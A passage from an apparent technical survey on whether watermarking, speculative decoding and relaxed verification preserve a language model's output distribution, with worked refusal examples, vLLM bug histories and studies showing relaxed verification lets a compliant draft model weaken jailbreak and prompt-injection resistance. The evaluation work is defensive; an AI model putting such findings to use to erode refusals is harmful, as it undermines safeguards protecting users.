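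The paper explains the gain by assuming that reward scores are normally distributed. The better of two independent responses then scores, on average, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four scores 1.03 above it. Two candidates are therefore enough to offset the loss if the watermark lowered the mean score by less than 0.56 standard deviations.

But this recovery doesn't show that the watermark caused the original loss. Choosing the best of four responses would also improve an unwatermarked model, and the study compares the selected responses with single unwatermarked ones. Selection changes the probabilities of whole responses, so even an unbiased watermark would lose its single-response guarantee.

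Alignment Resampling needs different candidates, which standard Gumbel-max can't supply under a fixed key, so it uses a modified sampler. This sampler still adds the keyed noise to the log probabilities, but then converts the results into new probabilities and draws a token at random instead of taking the maximum.

The extra draw makes the watermark biased. For two tokens, let $r$ be the less likely token's probability divided by the likelier one's. Averaged over keys, the likelier token's new probability is

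$$\frac{1}{1-r}+\frac{r\ln r}{(1-r)^2}.$$

If the original probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.816, matching the paper's numerical result. The paper emphasises that the probability never changes by more than about 0.08, but the relative change can be much larger for rare tokens. For example, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 to about 0.006. Over 100 steps like this, the chance of producing at least one such token rises from 10% to 45%.

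A provider could avoid this bias by generating each candidate with a different key, or by using SynthID-Text, which keeps some randomness under a fixed key. Choosing among the candidates would still change the distribution of the final response.

### An experiment with many keys

A tester could separate the possible causes by generating one response to every prompt under each of 50 watermark keys and with each of 50 ordinary seeds. Comparing the average refusal rates and their spread would show whether the watermark shifts refusals in general or only makes them depend more on the key. In the earlier example, where refusal rates varied between keys by 25 percentage points, the average over 50 keys would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, which is precise enough to check a rise of 43.5 points but not one of 3.9.

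The test should include several versions of Gumbel-max:

| Version | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all prompts, with masking within each response | The average matches ordinary sampling, but rates vary much more between keys than between seeds | Prompts share seeds |
| The same, without masking | The average shifts only when masking is off | Windows repeat within responses |
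| Fresh random numbers at every step, with no key | The average still shifts | The software samples from the wrong probabilities |

If the average shifted with masking but not with fresh random numbers, the tester should suspect the pseudorandom generator or the masking code. The altered-trajectory explanation would be right only if the shift remained when both worked correctly, which the induction proof rules out.

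The 680 over-refusal requests require 34,000 responses from each version, which is a modest number for a model as small as Phi-3-Mini. The five-key test by Sander and colleagues is a small experiment of this kind, but it measured accuracy rather than refusals. No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the refusal tests with many keys. Even so, the 2025 review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites Verma and colleagues' finding as evidence that watermarking can reduce truthfulness, safety and helpfulness.

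Researchers can run this experiment on open models but not on Gemini or Claude. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no provider has released matched outputs from a deployed model with and without its watermark, and users can't turn off the watermark in Claude.

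## Speculative decoding with exact verification

With exact verification, speculative decoding gives every response the same probability as the target model alone would, even if the draft model is bad or malicious. Leviathan and colleagues at Google Research developed the method, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023).

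### Drafting, checking and replacing

A large model has to read all its weights from memory to produce one token, and reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several proposed tokens in one pass therefore takes about as long as producing one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a target model with 70 billion parameters took 14.1 milliseconds per token, and a draft model with 4 billion took 1.8.

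Let $p$ be the target model's next-token probabilities and $q$ the draft model's. One round works as follows:

1. The draft model samples a few tokens, say $\gamma$ of them, one after another.
2. In a single pass, the target model computes its own probabilities at each of those positions and at the one after them.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each draft token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
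4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all later ones. It then draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$.
5. If it accepts all $\gamma$ tokens, it draws one more from the target model's probabilities.

Each round adds between 1 and $\gamma+1$ tokens to the response.

Suppose the target model begins its reply to a borderline request with "Sorry" (probability 0.6), "Sure" (0.3) or "Well" (0.1). The draft model is more compliant and gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

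| First word | Target | Draft | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Well | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "Sure" twice as often as the target model would, so the software rejects half of those proposals. It replaces each rejected "Sure" with "Sorry", because that is the only word the draft model proposes too rarely. The final probability of each word then matches the target model's exactly.

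The general proof has the same two parts. The draft model proposes $x$ and the software accepts it with probability

$$q(x)\min\Big(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big)=\min(p(x),q(x)).$$

The overall chance of a rejection is therefore $1-\sum_y\min(p(y),q(y))$, which equals $\sum_y\max(0,p(y)-q(y))$. This is also the number that normalises the replacement probabilities, so the two cancel, and the software produces $x$ as a replacement with probability $\max(0,p(x)-q(x))$. Adding the two parts gives

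$$\min(p(x),q(x))+\max(0,p(x)-q(x))=p(x).$$

The draft model affects only the speed. The chance of a rejection is the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$, here 0.3. If every position had the same acceptance rate of 0.7, drafting three tokens per round would produce about 2.5 tokens for each pass of the target model, according to a formula from Leviathan and colleagues.

If the software drew the replacement from $p$ itself, "Sorry" would have a probability of only $0.3+0.3\times0.6=0.48$ instead of $0.6$. Drawing from $p$ after a rejection is correct if the software accepts each draft token $x$ with the lower probability $p(x)/(Mq(x))$, where $M$ is the largest value of $p/q$. In the example $M=2$, so this older method accepts 50% of draft tokens instead of 70%.

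### From one token to a whole response

The induction proof for whole responses requires each new token to have the right probabilities given everything before it. Speculative decoding meets this requirement even though the draft model writes later tokens before the software has checked the earlier ones. If the software accepts the first draft token, the draft model wrote the second in the correct context. It also used a separate random number for the second token, so the outcome of the first check gives no further information about that token. If the software rejects the first token, it throws the second away.

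Each token therefore has the target model's probabilities, given the text so far, so a response of any length is as likely as it would be under the target model. The same is true of a set of responses, as long as each uses new random numbers. Repeating a phrase doesn't bring back an earlier random number, as it does in a watermark, so a model that labels 50 log entries after the same punctuation makes 50 separate draws.

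Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling and speculative decoding use their random numbers differently, so the two can produce different responses even with the same seed. At temperatures above zero, a tester has to compare rates or scores instead of texts.

Chen and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with speculative decoding on their 70-billion-parameter model. On a summarization task, ordinary sampling scored 0.112 and speculative decoding scored 0.114, while running 1.9 times as fast. On the programming problems in HumanEval, the scores were 45.1% and 47.0%, and speculative decoding was 2.5 times as fast. These percentages correspond to 74 and 77 problems out of 164, a difference that chance could easily produce.

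Zhang and colleagues included exact verification as a baseline in their attack tests. Their score is 0 for a system that performs like the draft model alone and 1 for one that performs like the target model. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, exact verification scored 1.02 on jailbreaks and 0.92 on prompt injection. With a Llama 3 target of the same size, it scored 0.91 on jailbreaks and 0.98 on prompt injection.

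Scores below 1 could mean that the draft model is influencing the output, but the scores are noisy with only 200 prompts per test. If the two models' resistance to attacks differed by 30 percentage points, the difference between a score of 0.91 and a score of 1 would be five or six prompts. Including the two tests of ordinary ability, six of the eight scores were below 1 and one was above. Chance alone would produce a split at least this skewed towards low scores about 6% of the time, so the results don't establish a fault.

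The speed-ups differed much more between tasks. For Qwen3, exact verification was 1.65 times as fast as ordinary decoding on HumanEval but only 1.05 times as fast on jailbreak prompts, probably because the small draft model's predictions often differ from the target model's on harmful requests, and each mismatch slows decoding. Relaxed verification recovers some of the lost speed.

### Conditions for exactness

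The proof depends on several conditions that software can violate. The table shows how violating them would affect the probability of "Sorry" in the example, which should be 0.6 unless stated otherwise.

| Condition | Example of a violation | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, accepting and replacing use independent random numbers | One number decides both which token to draft and whether to accept it | 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the order of the tokens along the interval from 0 to 1 |
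| The software uses the probabilities with which the draft model actually sampled | It accepts as if each draft token had been certain, but draws replacements in proportion to $\max(0,p-q)$ | 0.81 |
| The target model's temperature and truncation settings are those of the reference model | The reference model keeps only the top two tokens, but the software forgets to apply this | 0.6 instead of 0.67 |
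| The checking pass gives the same target probabilities as ordinary decoding | The checking pass uses an altered model that gives "Sorry" 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reusing random numbers can do more harm in speculative decoding than in watermarking. If drafting and acceptance use the same random number, the probabilities are wrong even for a single token.

Independence between rounds also matters. According to Modular's *rejection_sampler* documentation, a program that calls the sampler in the MAX software has to pass in a new seed at every execution. A program that didn't would use the same random numbers in every round, and its output would be wrong in the same way as the two coins with one seed.

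The simplest way to satisfy the conditions is to use the same temperature and truncation for the draft and target models, as Leviathan and colleagues did in all their experiments. But only the target model's settings have to match the reference model's. The draft model can use different settings if the software computes $q$ with them.

The target distribution can itself be modified. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses speculative decoding to speed up a method that combines the probabilities of a strong and a weak model. Its proof applies to the combined distribution, even if the method also rules out some tokens and rescales the rest. A ruled-out token has a target probability of zero, so the software always rejects it. The output then matches that of the combined system, which may refuse more or less often than the strong model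 alone.

The last condition holds only approximately on real hardware, which can round numbers differently when checking several tokens at once than when producing them one at a time. Chen and colleagues therefore claim to preserve the distribution "within hardware numerics".

### Faults in serving software

vLLM's *rejection_sampler* documentation states that its code strictly follows the algorithm of Leviathan and colleagues. Programmers working on vLLM have nevertheless reported several faults in how the package supplied that code with probabilities and random numbers.

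In April 2025, vLLM sampled draft tokens at random but ignored their probabilities when checking them. In *Always use argmax for sampling draft tokens*, WoosukKwon (2025), who works on vLLM, called this a bug at temperatures above zero. It seems to violate the second condition, but whether it biased the output depends on how vLLM drew replacements for rejected tokens.

Suppose the software treats every draft token $x$ as if the draft model had been certain of it. It accepts $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and otherwise draws from the target model's probabilities with $x$ removed. Any other token $y$ then appears with probability

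$$(1-p(x))\cdot\frac{p(y)}{1-p(x)}=p(y).$$

This is exact for any draft token, however the draft model chose it, as long as the choice is independent of the random numbers used for checking. The only drawback is slower decoding, as in the "Sorry" example, where the acceptance rate falls from 70% to 37%. The bias in the table arises only if the software combines this acceptance rule with the replacement rule for the true draft probabilities.

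WoosukKwon fixed the problem by making the draft model always propose its top token, which makes it correct to treat each proposal as having probability 1. At temperature 0.8, the average accepted length was 2.66 tokens, down from 3.11 with random drafting. The change made no difference at temperature 0.

*Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection* (bedeks, 2026) describes a similar fault found a year later. The software again failed to pass the draft probabilities to the checking step, which fell back on a rule that doesn't need them. Supplying the probabilities raised the acceptance rate from about 22% to 45%. If the fallback treats each draft token as certain, we would expect a low acceptance rate but no bias, and no bias was reported.

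A seeding fault from May 2025 is potentially more serious. Large models often run on several processors at once, and each worker process must accept the same tokens. According to luyuzhe111 (2025), the workers could accept different numbers of tokens when a request had no seed and the temperature was above zero. They would then hold different versions of the text so far. The next probabilities could combine calculations for different contexts, a case the proof does not cover.

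While adding random sampling to a new version of vLLM, LiuXiaoxuanPKU (2025) found speculative decoding incompatible with top-k and top-p truncation, and planned to turn it off for requests that used either. Those requests would lose the speedup, but their output would remain exact.

vLLM's *Speculative decoding* guide cites a test that the sampler's output converges to the target distribution. A test like this can detect a wrong replacement rule. If it runs the sampler in isolation, though, it won't detect random numbers that repeat between rounds or workers that disagree. To find those faults, a tester would need whole responses from the complete system at the temperature that customers use.

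### A safety study at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the target model gives its top token a probability of 1. The exact rule then accepts a draft token if it is the top token, and otherwise replaces it with the top token. Apart from rounding errors, the output is the text the target model would have written alone.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether vLLM achieves this in practice. The main experiment used three pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families, with target models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each pair answered 953 prompts, of which 468 tested refusals, jailbreaks, social bias or truthfulness, and the rest tested general knowledge and reasoning.

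With exact verification, 2,592 of the 2,859 outputs (90.66%) were byte-for-byte identical to the target model's. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. An automatic classifier gave a different safety verdict in only 10 of these cases, or 0.35% of all outputs and 0.7% of the 1,404 that tested safety. The refusal rate on openly harmful requests was the same with and without speculative decoding for every pair.

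Kadadekar also trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model to be harmful, by swapping the labels in a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers so that the model learned to prefer the answers people had rejected. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original. But when it drafted for the unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, all 4,006 outputs were byte-identical to those produced with the original draft model.

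The study's headline figure is a largest refusal effect of 0.024. It measures effects with Cohen's $h$, which compares two rates:

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

By convention, effect sizes below 0.2 count as trivial. The abstract presents an effect size of 0.024 as a comparison between the target model alone and speculative decoding, but that run also switched to a different 16-bit number format. One model's refusal rate fell from 79% to 78% in that run. With the same number format, every refusal comparison gave an effect size of exactly zero. On other safety tasks, changing the format had effects of up to 0.054.

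Of the 44,066 additional outputs with a matching comparison, 24,036 add no evidence because they came from repeating the tests with two other seeds. Greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers, so the new seeds produced the same text again. The study also includes a 70-billion-parameter target model, which refused 83.9% of harmful requests with speculative decoding. Kadadekar didn't run that model without speculative decoding, so the comparison covers only small models.

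Kadadekar counts effects below 0.1 as consistent with no change, but chose this cutoff after seeing the data and recommends 0.2 for future use. The observed effects are far below both values. Limited statistical power is a more important limitation, because for a single pair of models the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 8 percentage points or larger.

Most importantly, greedy decoding doesn't use the parts of the algorithm where the reported faults occurred. It makes no random decisions, and the draft model's probabilities don't affect the outcome. Software with the seeding fault could therefore pass a test with greedy decoding and still produce the wrong distribution at temperature 1. The harmful draft model would also be a good test at temperature 1, because a mistake in the acceptance or replacement rule causes the largest errors when the two models' probabilities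 differ greatly.

### Combining a watermark with speculative decoding

A provider that uses a watermark with speculative decoding has to decide which random choices the watermark key controls, and that decision can slow generation or make the watermark harder to detect.

Dathathri and colleagues developed two algorithms for SynthID-Text. The high-detectability version preserves the watermark's strength but may accept fewer draft tokens. The fast version preserves speed, provided the watermark has the per-token guarantee, but may make the watermark harder to detect. They recommend the fast version when speed matters in production, and they trained a scoring function to improve detection for it.

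Gumbel-max gives a simple illustration of the conflict. Once the seed is fixed, the watermarked target model has only one possible next token. Suppose the draft model uses Gumbel-max with the same seed, and the software accepts its token only if it is the one that the target model would choose. This preserves the full watermark. By the waiting-time argument for Gumbel-max, the two models choose the same token with probability

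$$\sum_x\frac{1}{\sum_y\max\left(\frac{p(y)}{p(x)},\frac{q(y)}{q(x)}\right)}.$$

For the "Sorry" example, the acceptance rate is about 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 of ordinary speculative decoding. The loss depends on the probabilities. The earlier general lower bound of $(1-d)/(1+d)$ allows the acceptance rate to be as low as 0.54 when the two distributions are 0.3 apart.

Alternatively, the draft model could use the watermark while the software applies the ordinary acceptance rule with a fresh random number. Averaged over seeds, the draft model still proposes tokens with probabilities $q$, so the usual proof applies and the acceptance rate stays at 0.70. But when the seed makes the draft model propose "Sure", the software replaces it with "Sorry" half the time. The detector can't identify these replacements from the key, so its evidence is weaker.

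*Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) shows how to avoid this loss by making the acceptance decision pseudorandom as well, so that the key also determines whether the software accepts each draft token. The paper derives the best achievable combinations of strength and speed for existing schemes, using a measure of strength tied to how easily a statistical test can detect the watermark. It proves that pseudorandom acceptance reaches the maximum strength without any loss of speed, and detection improved at the same speed in its experiments. How well this watermark survives editing is still unknown.

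Resolving the conflict this way makes the combined system depend more on its key. If the key determines the draft, the acceptance decision and the replacement, a repeated seed repeats all three. The pseudorandom numbers used for these choices must also be independent of one another, or the output is biased even on average over keys.

In the "Sorry" example, two independent responses begin with the same word 46% of the time. With a shared seed, this rises to 70% if the key controls the draft and the replacement but not the acceptance decision, and to 100% if acceptance is pseudorandom too. Adding speculative decoding to a watermarked model can therefore change how similar repeated answers are, even though both methods are exact for a single token.

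## Small per-token errors over long outputs

If a system gets each token's probabilities slightly wrong, the induction proof no longer shows that the probabilities of whole responses are right. A similar argument still gives an upper limit on their error, and this limit depends on the response's length and on how one measures the per-token error.

### Two limits on the total error

Suppose that in every context, the modified system's next-token probabilities are within a total variation distance $d$ of the reference model's. Imagine running both systems side by side, with random numbers chosen so that they produce the same token as often as possible. This pairing is called a *coupling*. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) notes that, under the best coupling, draws from two distributions differ with a probability exactly equal to their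 total variation distance. (Exact speculative decoding is a coupling of this kind, which is why its rejection rate equals that distance.)

As long as the two systems have written the same text, they face the same context, so their next tokens match with probability at least $1-d$. They therefore agree on all $T$ tokens with probability at least $(1-d)^T$. The rate of any event can differ between them only through the runs in which their texts differ, so

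$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le 1-(1-d)^T\le Td.$$

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proves the same bound for independent yes-or-no draws. For language models, *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the simpler limit, in which the error grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

With $d=0.0001$ and $T=10{,}000$, the bound is 0.63. If the reference model refused 95% of harmful requests, the modified system could refuse as few as 32% and still satisfy the bound.

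The KL divergence gives a different limit. Because it adds up along a response (the *chain rule*), an average of 0.000001 nats per token (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms) becomes 0.01 over 10,000 tokens. *Pinsker's inequality* converts this into a total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\|Q)}=\sqrt{0.005}\approx 0.07.$$

The rate of any event can then differ by at most about seven percentage points. This limit grows only with the square root of the response's length, so making a response 100 times as long raises the limit tenfold.

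In the second example, the KL divergence of 0.000001 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.0007 per token, seven times the $d$ in the first example, so the errors aren't necessarily smaller. That distance alone would give a coupling bound of 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. The KL divergence is more informative because it is small only if the probabilities are close in ratio as well as in difference.

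### When errors add up and when they cancel

Both limits describe worst cases, and two systems with the same $d$ can end up very far apart or hardly apart at all.

Suppose the modified system produces a forbidden token with probability 0.0001 at every step, while the reference model never does. After 10,000 tokens, the forbidden token appears in 63% of the modified system's responses and none of the reference model's, a difference exactly equal to the coupling bound.

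Now suppose both systems write random bits, but the modified one produces a 1 with probability 0.5001 instead of 0.5. The distance per token is again 0.0001. Over 10,000 bits, the expected number of ones rises by 1, while its standard deviation is 50. The total variation distance between whole responses is only about 0.008. The KL divergence per token does differ between the two examples, at 0.0001 nats for the forbidden token and 0.00000002 nats for the bits.

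Errors therefore add up when each one is another chance of an outcome that can't be undone, such as an agent deleting a file. They matter much less when random variation is far larger or when later text corrects them. One changed token can change everything after it, but the distance can grow at most in proportion to length, provided that $d$ holds in every context, including the unusual ones that an earlier error can lead to.

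The average divergence can be small even when the divergence in a rare context is large. Li and colleagues prove that a small total KL divergence does not limit the largest divergence at a single token. If one context occurs in one response in 10,000 and has a divergence of 1, with no divergence anywhere else, the total is just 0.0001. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so a tester should measure the divergence on them separately. Large errors at single tokens occur in practice. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the same weights running in two software packages. The average difference in token probabilities was small, but the difference reached 1.0 for some tokens.

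A tester who can read both systems' probabilities can estimate the total variation distance between them instead of relying on worst-case bounds. The distance equals the average of $\max(0,\,1-Q(y)/P(y))$ over responses $y$ sampled from the reference model, where $P(y)$ is the reference model's probability of $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the other system's. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 responses per prompt give a standard error of at most 0.005. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies this kind of estimation.

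### What relaxed verification samples from

Relaxed verification makes a good test case because it changes the probabilities on purpose, to gain speed.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) works out which distributions the relaxed rules really sample from. The table applies its formulas to the borderline request from the previous section, where the more compliant draft model gives "Sorry" 0.3, "Sure" 0.6 and "Well" 0.1:

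| Rule | Sorry | Sure | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lenience: no token may exceed 1/0.75 times its target probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Interpolation: an equal mixture of target and draft | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Truncation-based: accept any token at least 30% as likely as the target's top token | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

The truncation-based rule checks only whether a token is on the allowed list, so the draft model's probabilities determine which allowed token is chosen. With the same truncation, the target model would start with "Sorry" two thirds of the time, whereas this system starts with "Sure" that often.

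Lenience is useful for safety because its cap also keeps rare tokens rare. At the setting in the table, a token with a target probability of 0.0001 can't rise above 0.00013. The cap seems to protect quality too. On a set of programming problems, rules with the cap solved 75% to 76%, about as many as exact verification, while rules without it solved 50% to 66%. One relaxed rule without a cap adds a constant to the acceptance probability. With a constant of 0.1, a token that the target model never produces but the draft model proposes half the time appears with probability 0.05.

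Developers usually check relaxed rules on accuracy benchmarks. *Hibana* (2026), a system for running agents on personal devices, multiplies the acceptance probability by up to 1.65 for tokens that rank in the target model's top two and score close to the top one. It accepted 26% to 43% more tokens per step with no clear loss in accuracy. The same rule would raise "Sure" from 0.30 to 0.49 in the borderline request.

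Even the effect on accuracy depends on the test. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* compared SpecCascade, a truncation-based method, with a target model that used the same truncation. SpecCascade's accuracy was 0.38 percentage points lower than the target model's on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 6.67 points lower on the much harder AIME. Earlier studies had compared such methods with a target model without truncation, which performs worse, so the loss looked smaller.

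### Six relaxed methods under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed methods on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and compared the results with those on coding (HumanEval) and mathematics (GSM8K). The main experiments ran at temperature 0 and paired each 8-billion-parameter target model with a smaller draft model from the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters for Qwen3 and 1 billion for Llama 3. They ran each method at many settings, from cautious to aggressive.

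Their score, introduced in the previous section, measures how much of the target model's advantage the combined system retains:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{system's score}-\text{draft's score}}{\text{target's score}-\text{draft's score}}.$$

For Qwen3, average retention was about 0.74 on the two attack tests and 0.90 on coding and mathematics. For Llama 3, it was 0.72 and 0.87. Converting retention back into percentages shows what this means for users. The table gives the share of attacks resisted or problems solved:

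| Test | Draft alone | Target alone | Exact verification | Relaxed, average | Relaxed retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3 | 19.5% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 74.2% | 0.78 |
| Jailbreaks, Llama 3 | 10.5% | 91.5% | 84.1% | 65.7% | 0.68 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen3 | 3.0% | 82.0% | 75.3% | 58.3% | 0.70 |
| Prompt injection, Llama 3 | 6.0% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 64.1% | 0.76 |
| Coding, Qwen3 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 79.6% | 0.87 |
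| Coding, Llama 3 | 42.7% | 70.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 90.1% | 0.93 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 | 41.0% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 0.92 |

For Llama 3, the jailbreak success rate rose from 8.5% to 34.3%, while the share of mathematics problems solved fell by only 3.5 percentage points. The gap is this large partly because the draft models resist attacks poorly. Retention, which adjusts for this, is still lower on the attack tests.

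The averages depend on which settings the researchers included, some of which may be too aggressive for real use. Resistance to attacks often began to fall when the system accepted about 30% of draft tokens, while performance on coding and mathematics often didn't fall until about 70%. Results also varied by method. SpecCascade kept 57% of Qwen3's resistance to jailbreaks, while MARS, which accepts the target model's second choice when its score is close to the top one, kept 99% but was hardly faster than ordinary decoding on the jailbreak prompts.

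Even exact verification doesn't always score 1. Its lowest score, for Llama 3 on jailbreaks, means that about 15 more of the 200 attacks succeeded than against the target model alone. If the two runs were independent random samples, this gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, which isn't very surprising among eight comparisons. At temperature 0, however, the two runs should produce the same text apart from rounding errors, and rounding errors changed fewer than 1% of safety verdicts in Kadadekar's tests. The language model that judged the attacks may have added noise, or the implementation may have a fault.

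Comparing the relaxed methods with exact verification, rather than with a retention of 1, removes any error common to both. Retention then falls by 0.22 to 0.24 on the attack tests and by 0.06 to 0.12 on coding and mathematics, so the loss is still larger on the attack tests.

The speed measurements help explain it. On coding and mathematics, relaxing the rule raised the average speed-up only from 1.73 to 1.79 for Qwen3 and from 1.81 to 1.85 for Llama 3. On the attack tests, the speed-up rose from 1.05 to 1.49 for Qwen3 and from 1.35 to 1.69 for Llama 3. The draft and target models often differ on whether to comply with harmful requests, so much of the extra speed there comes from accepting the draft model's choice.

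Kadadekar found no detectable safety change from another relaxed rule, *typical acceptance*, also at temperature 0. For each pair of models, only two to four of 953 verdicts changed. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' study, because the rules differ in which scores they use. At temperature 0, the target model gives all its probability to one token, so typical acceptance has almost nothing to relax. Some of Zhang and colleagues' rules use the scores from before the temperature is applied, so they can still accept the target model's second choice.

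### Why early tokens matter most

The coupling bound treats every token as equally important. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't. Let $M$ be a response's score on some test, between 0 and 1. Let $I_t$ be the sensitivity at position $t$, which is the largest difference that the choice of this one token can make to the expected score if the reference model writes the rest. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[M]-\mathbb{E}_P[M]\big|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}_t\cdot I_t\big],$$

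where $\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the total variation distance at position $t$, and the average is over the contexts that the modified system produces.

To prove the bound, consider a system that uses the relaxed rule for the first $s$ tokens and the exact rule for the rest. Raising $s$ by one changes the rule at a single position, which changes the expected score by at most the distance between the two rules at that position times the sensitivity. Raising $s$ from zero to the full length turns the exact system into the fully relaxed one, so the total change in expected score is at most the sum of these per-position bounds.

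Suppose a reply that begins with "Sorry" becomes a refusal 98% of the time, and one that begins with "Sure" 3% of the time. The sensitivity of the first token is then at least 0.95. The lenient rule in the table above moves 0.1 of probability from "Sorry" to "Sure", which lowers the refusal rate by 9.5 percentage points. If the choice of the 500th token can change the chance of refusal by at most 0.001, the same error there changes the refusal rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. In a mathematical solution, by contrast, a mistake at almost any step can make the final answer wrong.

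The measurements are consistent with this. Under the relaxed rules, the distance from the target model was largest at the first few tokens and then fell quickly. On the attack tests, sensitivity was also concentrated at the start, but on coding and mathematics it was spread more evenly over the response.

The researchers estimated sensitivity by trying only the most likely tokens at each position, but the theorem covers the whole vocabulary. Even late in a harmful answer, an unlikely token could begin an apology, so the true sensitivity $I_t$ may stay high. The estimates are good evidence about the cause, but they can't be used with the theorem to give a numerical guarantee.

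Their remedy, SecureSD, uses the exact rule for the first $L$ tokens of a response and the relaxed rule after that. The table shows average retention on the attack tests:

| Tokens under the exact rule | Jailbreaks, Qwen3 | Jailbreaks, Llama 3 | Prompt injection, Qwen3 | Prompt injection, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
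| 8 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| All | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Strictly checking a single token was enough to restore Qwen3's resistance to jailbreaks, but Llama 3 needed about four, possibly because a refusal such as "I can't help" shares its first word with a compliant reply, so the choice between them comes slightly later. Strictly checking four tokens changed the speed-up on jailbreaks by less than 0.01 and had little effect on retention on coding and mathematics.

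The gains on jailbreaks were similar at temperatures from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested delayed attacks, which aim to take effect after the strictly checked opening. With the exact rule applied to the first 12 tokens, Qwen3 resisted 60.5% of these attacks, compared with 41.5% under relaxed verification alone and 62.5% for the target model. Checking the opening strictly seems to help later in the response too, because both models then continue from text that the target model would have written.

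Other researchers try to learn where relaxation is safe. *DIVERSED* (2026) shows that accepting a mismatched token is harmless at some positions but leads to a wrong answer at others, and trains a small network to set how much to relax in each context. The accuracy of such methods depends on their training data. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* trained such a judge on mathematics and programming problems, and changing the mix of training data lowered accuracy on a tool-use test from 88% to 63%. Training only on such problems also gives a judge no basis for treating "Sure" in place of "Sorry" as a serious mistake.

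### Drift in long reasoning and agent tasks

In long tasks, it is easy to confuse a change in the text of one run with a change in how often something happens. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran the same coding agent repeatedly on the same tasks. At temperature 1, the median run diverged from another at the fifth token. At temperature 0, divergence took 56 tokens, and the runs could still end in different strategies with opposite outcomes. Because all these runs came from one system, early divergence alone isn't evidence that a modification has changed the model's behaviour.

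Temperature 0 makes single runs more fragile. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999, a change of 0.0002 in each can swap them. The total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap is tiny for sampling at temperature 1 but is 1 for greedy decoding, so a bound for sampling doesn't apply to greedy decoding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise matters mainly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and that longer answers are more exposed because they have more tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that near-ties explain why one greedy response changed with the other requests processed alongside it, although it didn't record the scores at the point of divergence.

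*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 varied between 12 hardware and batch settings, using greedy decoding at 16-bit precision. The standard deviation was up to 9 percentage points. The test has 30 problems, so a model that solved each with an independent probability of one half would also have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The small numerical differences between settings therefore acted much like new random seeds, making single results unreliable. This variation isn't evidence that the differences made the model better or worse on average.

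*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training for reasoning. At more than 98% of positions, the two versions gave almost the same next-token probabilities. The researchers then had the trained version solve AIME 2024 problems, but drew the token from the untrained version wherever the two disagreed strongly. This changed about 29 tokens per response, or 5%, and accuracy fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly the untrained model's level. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

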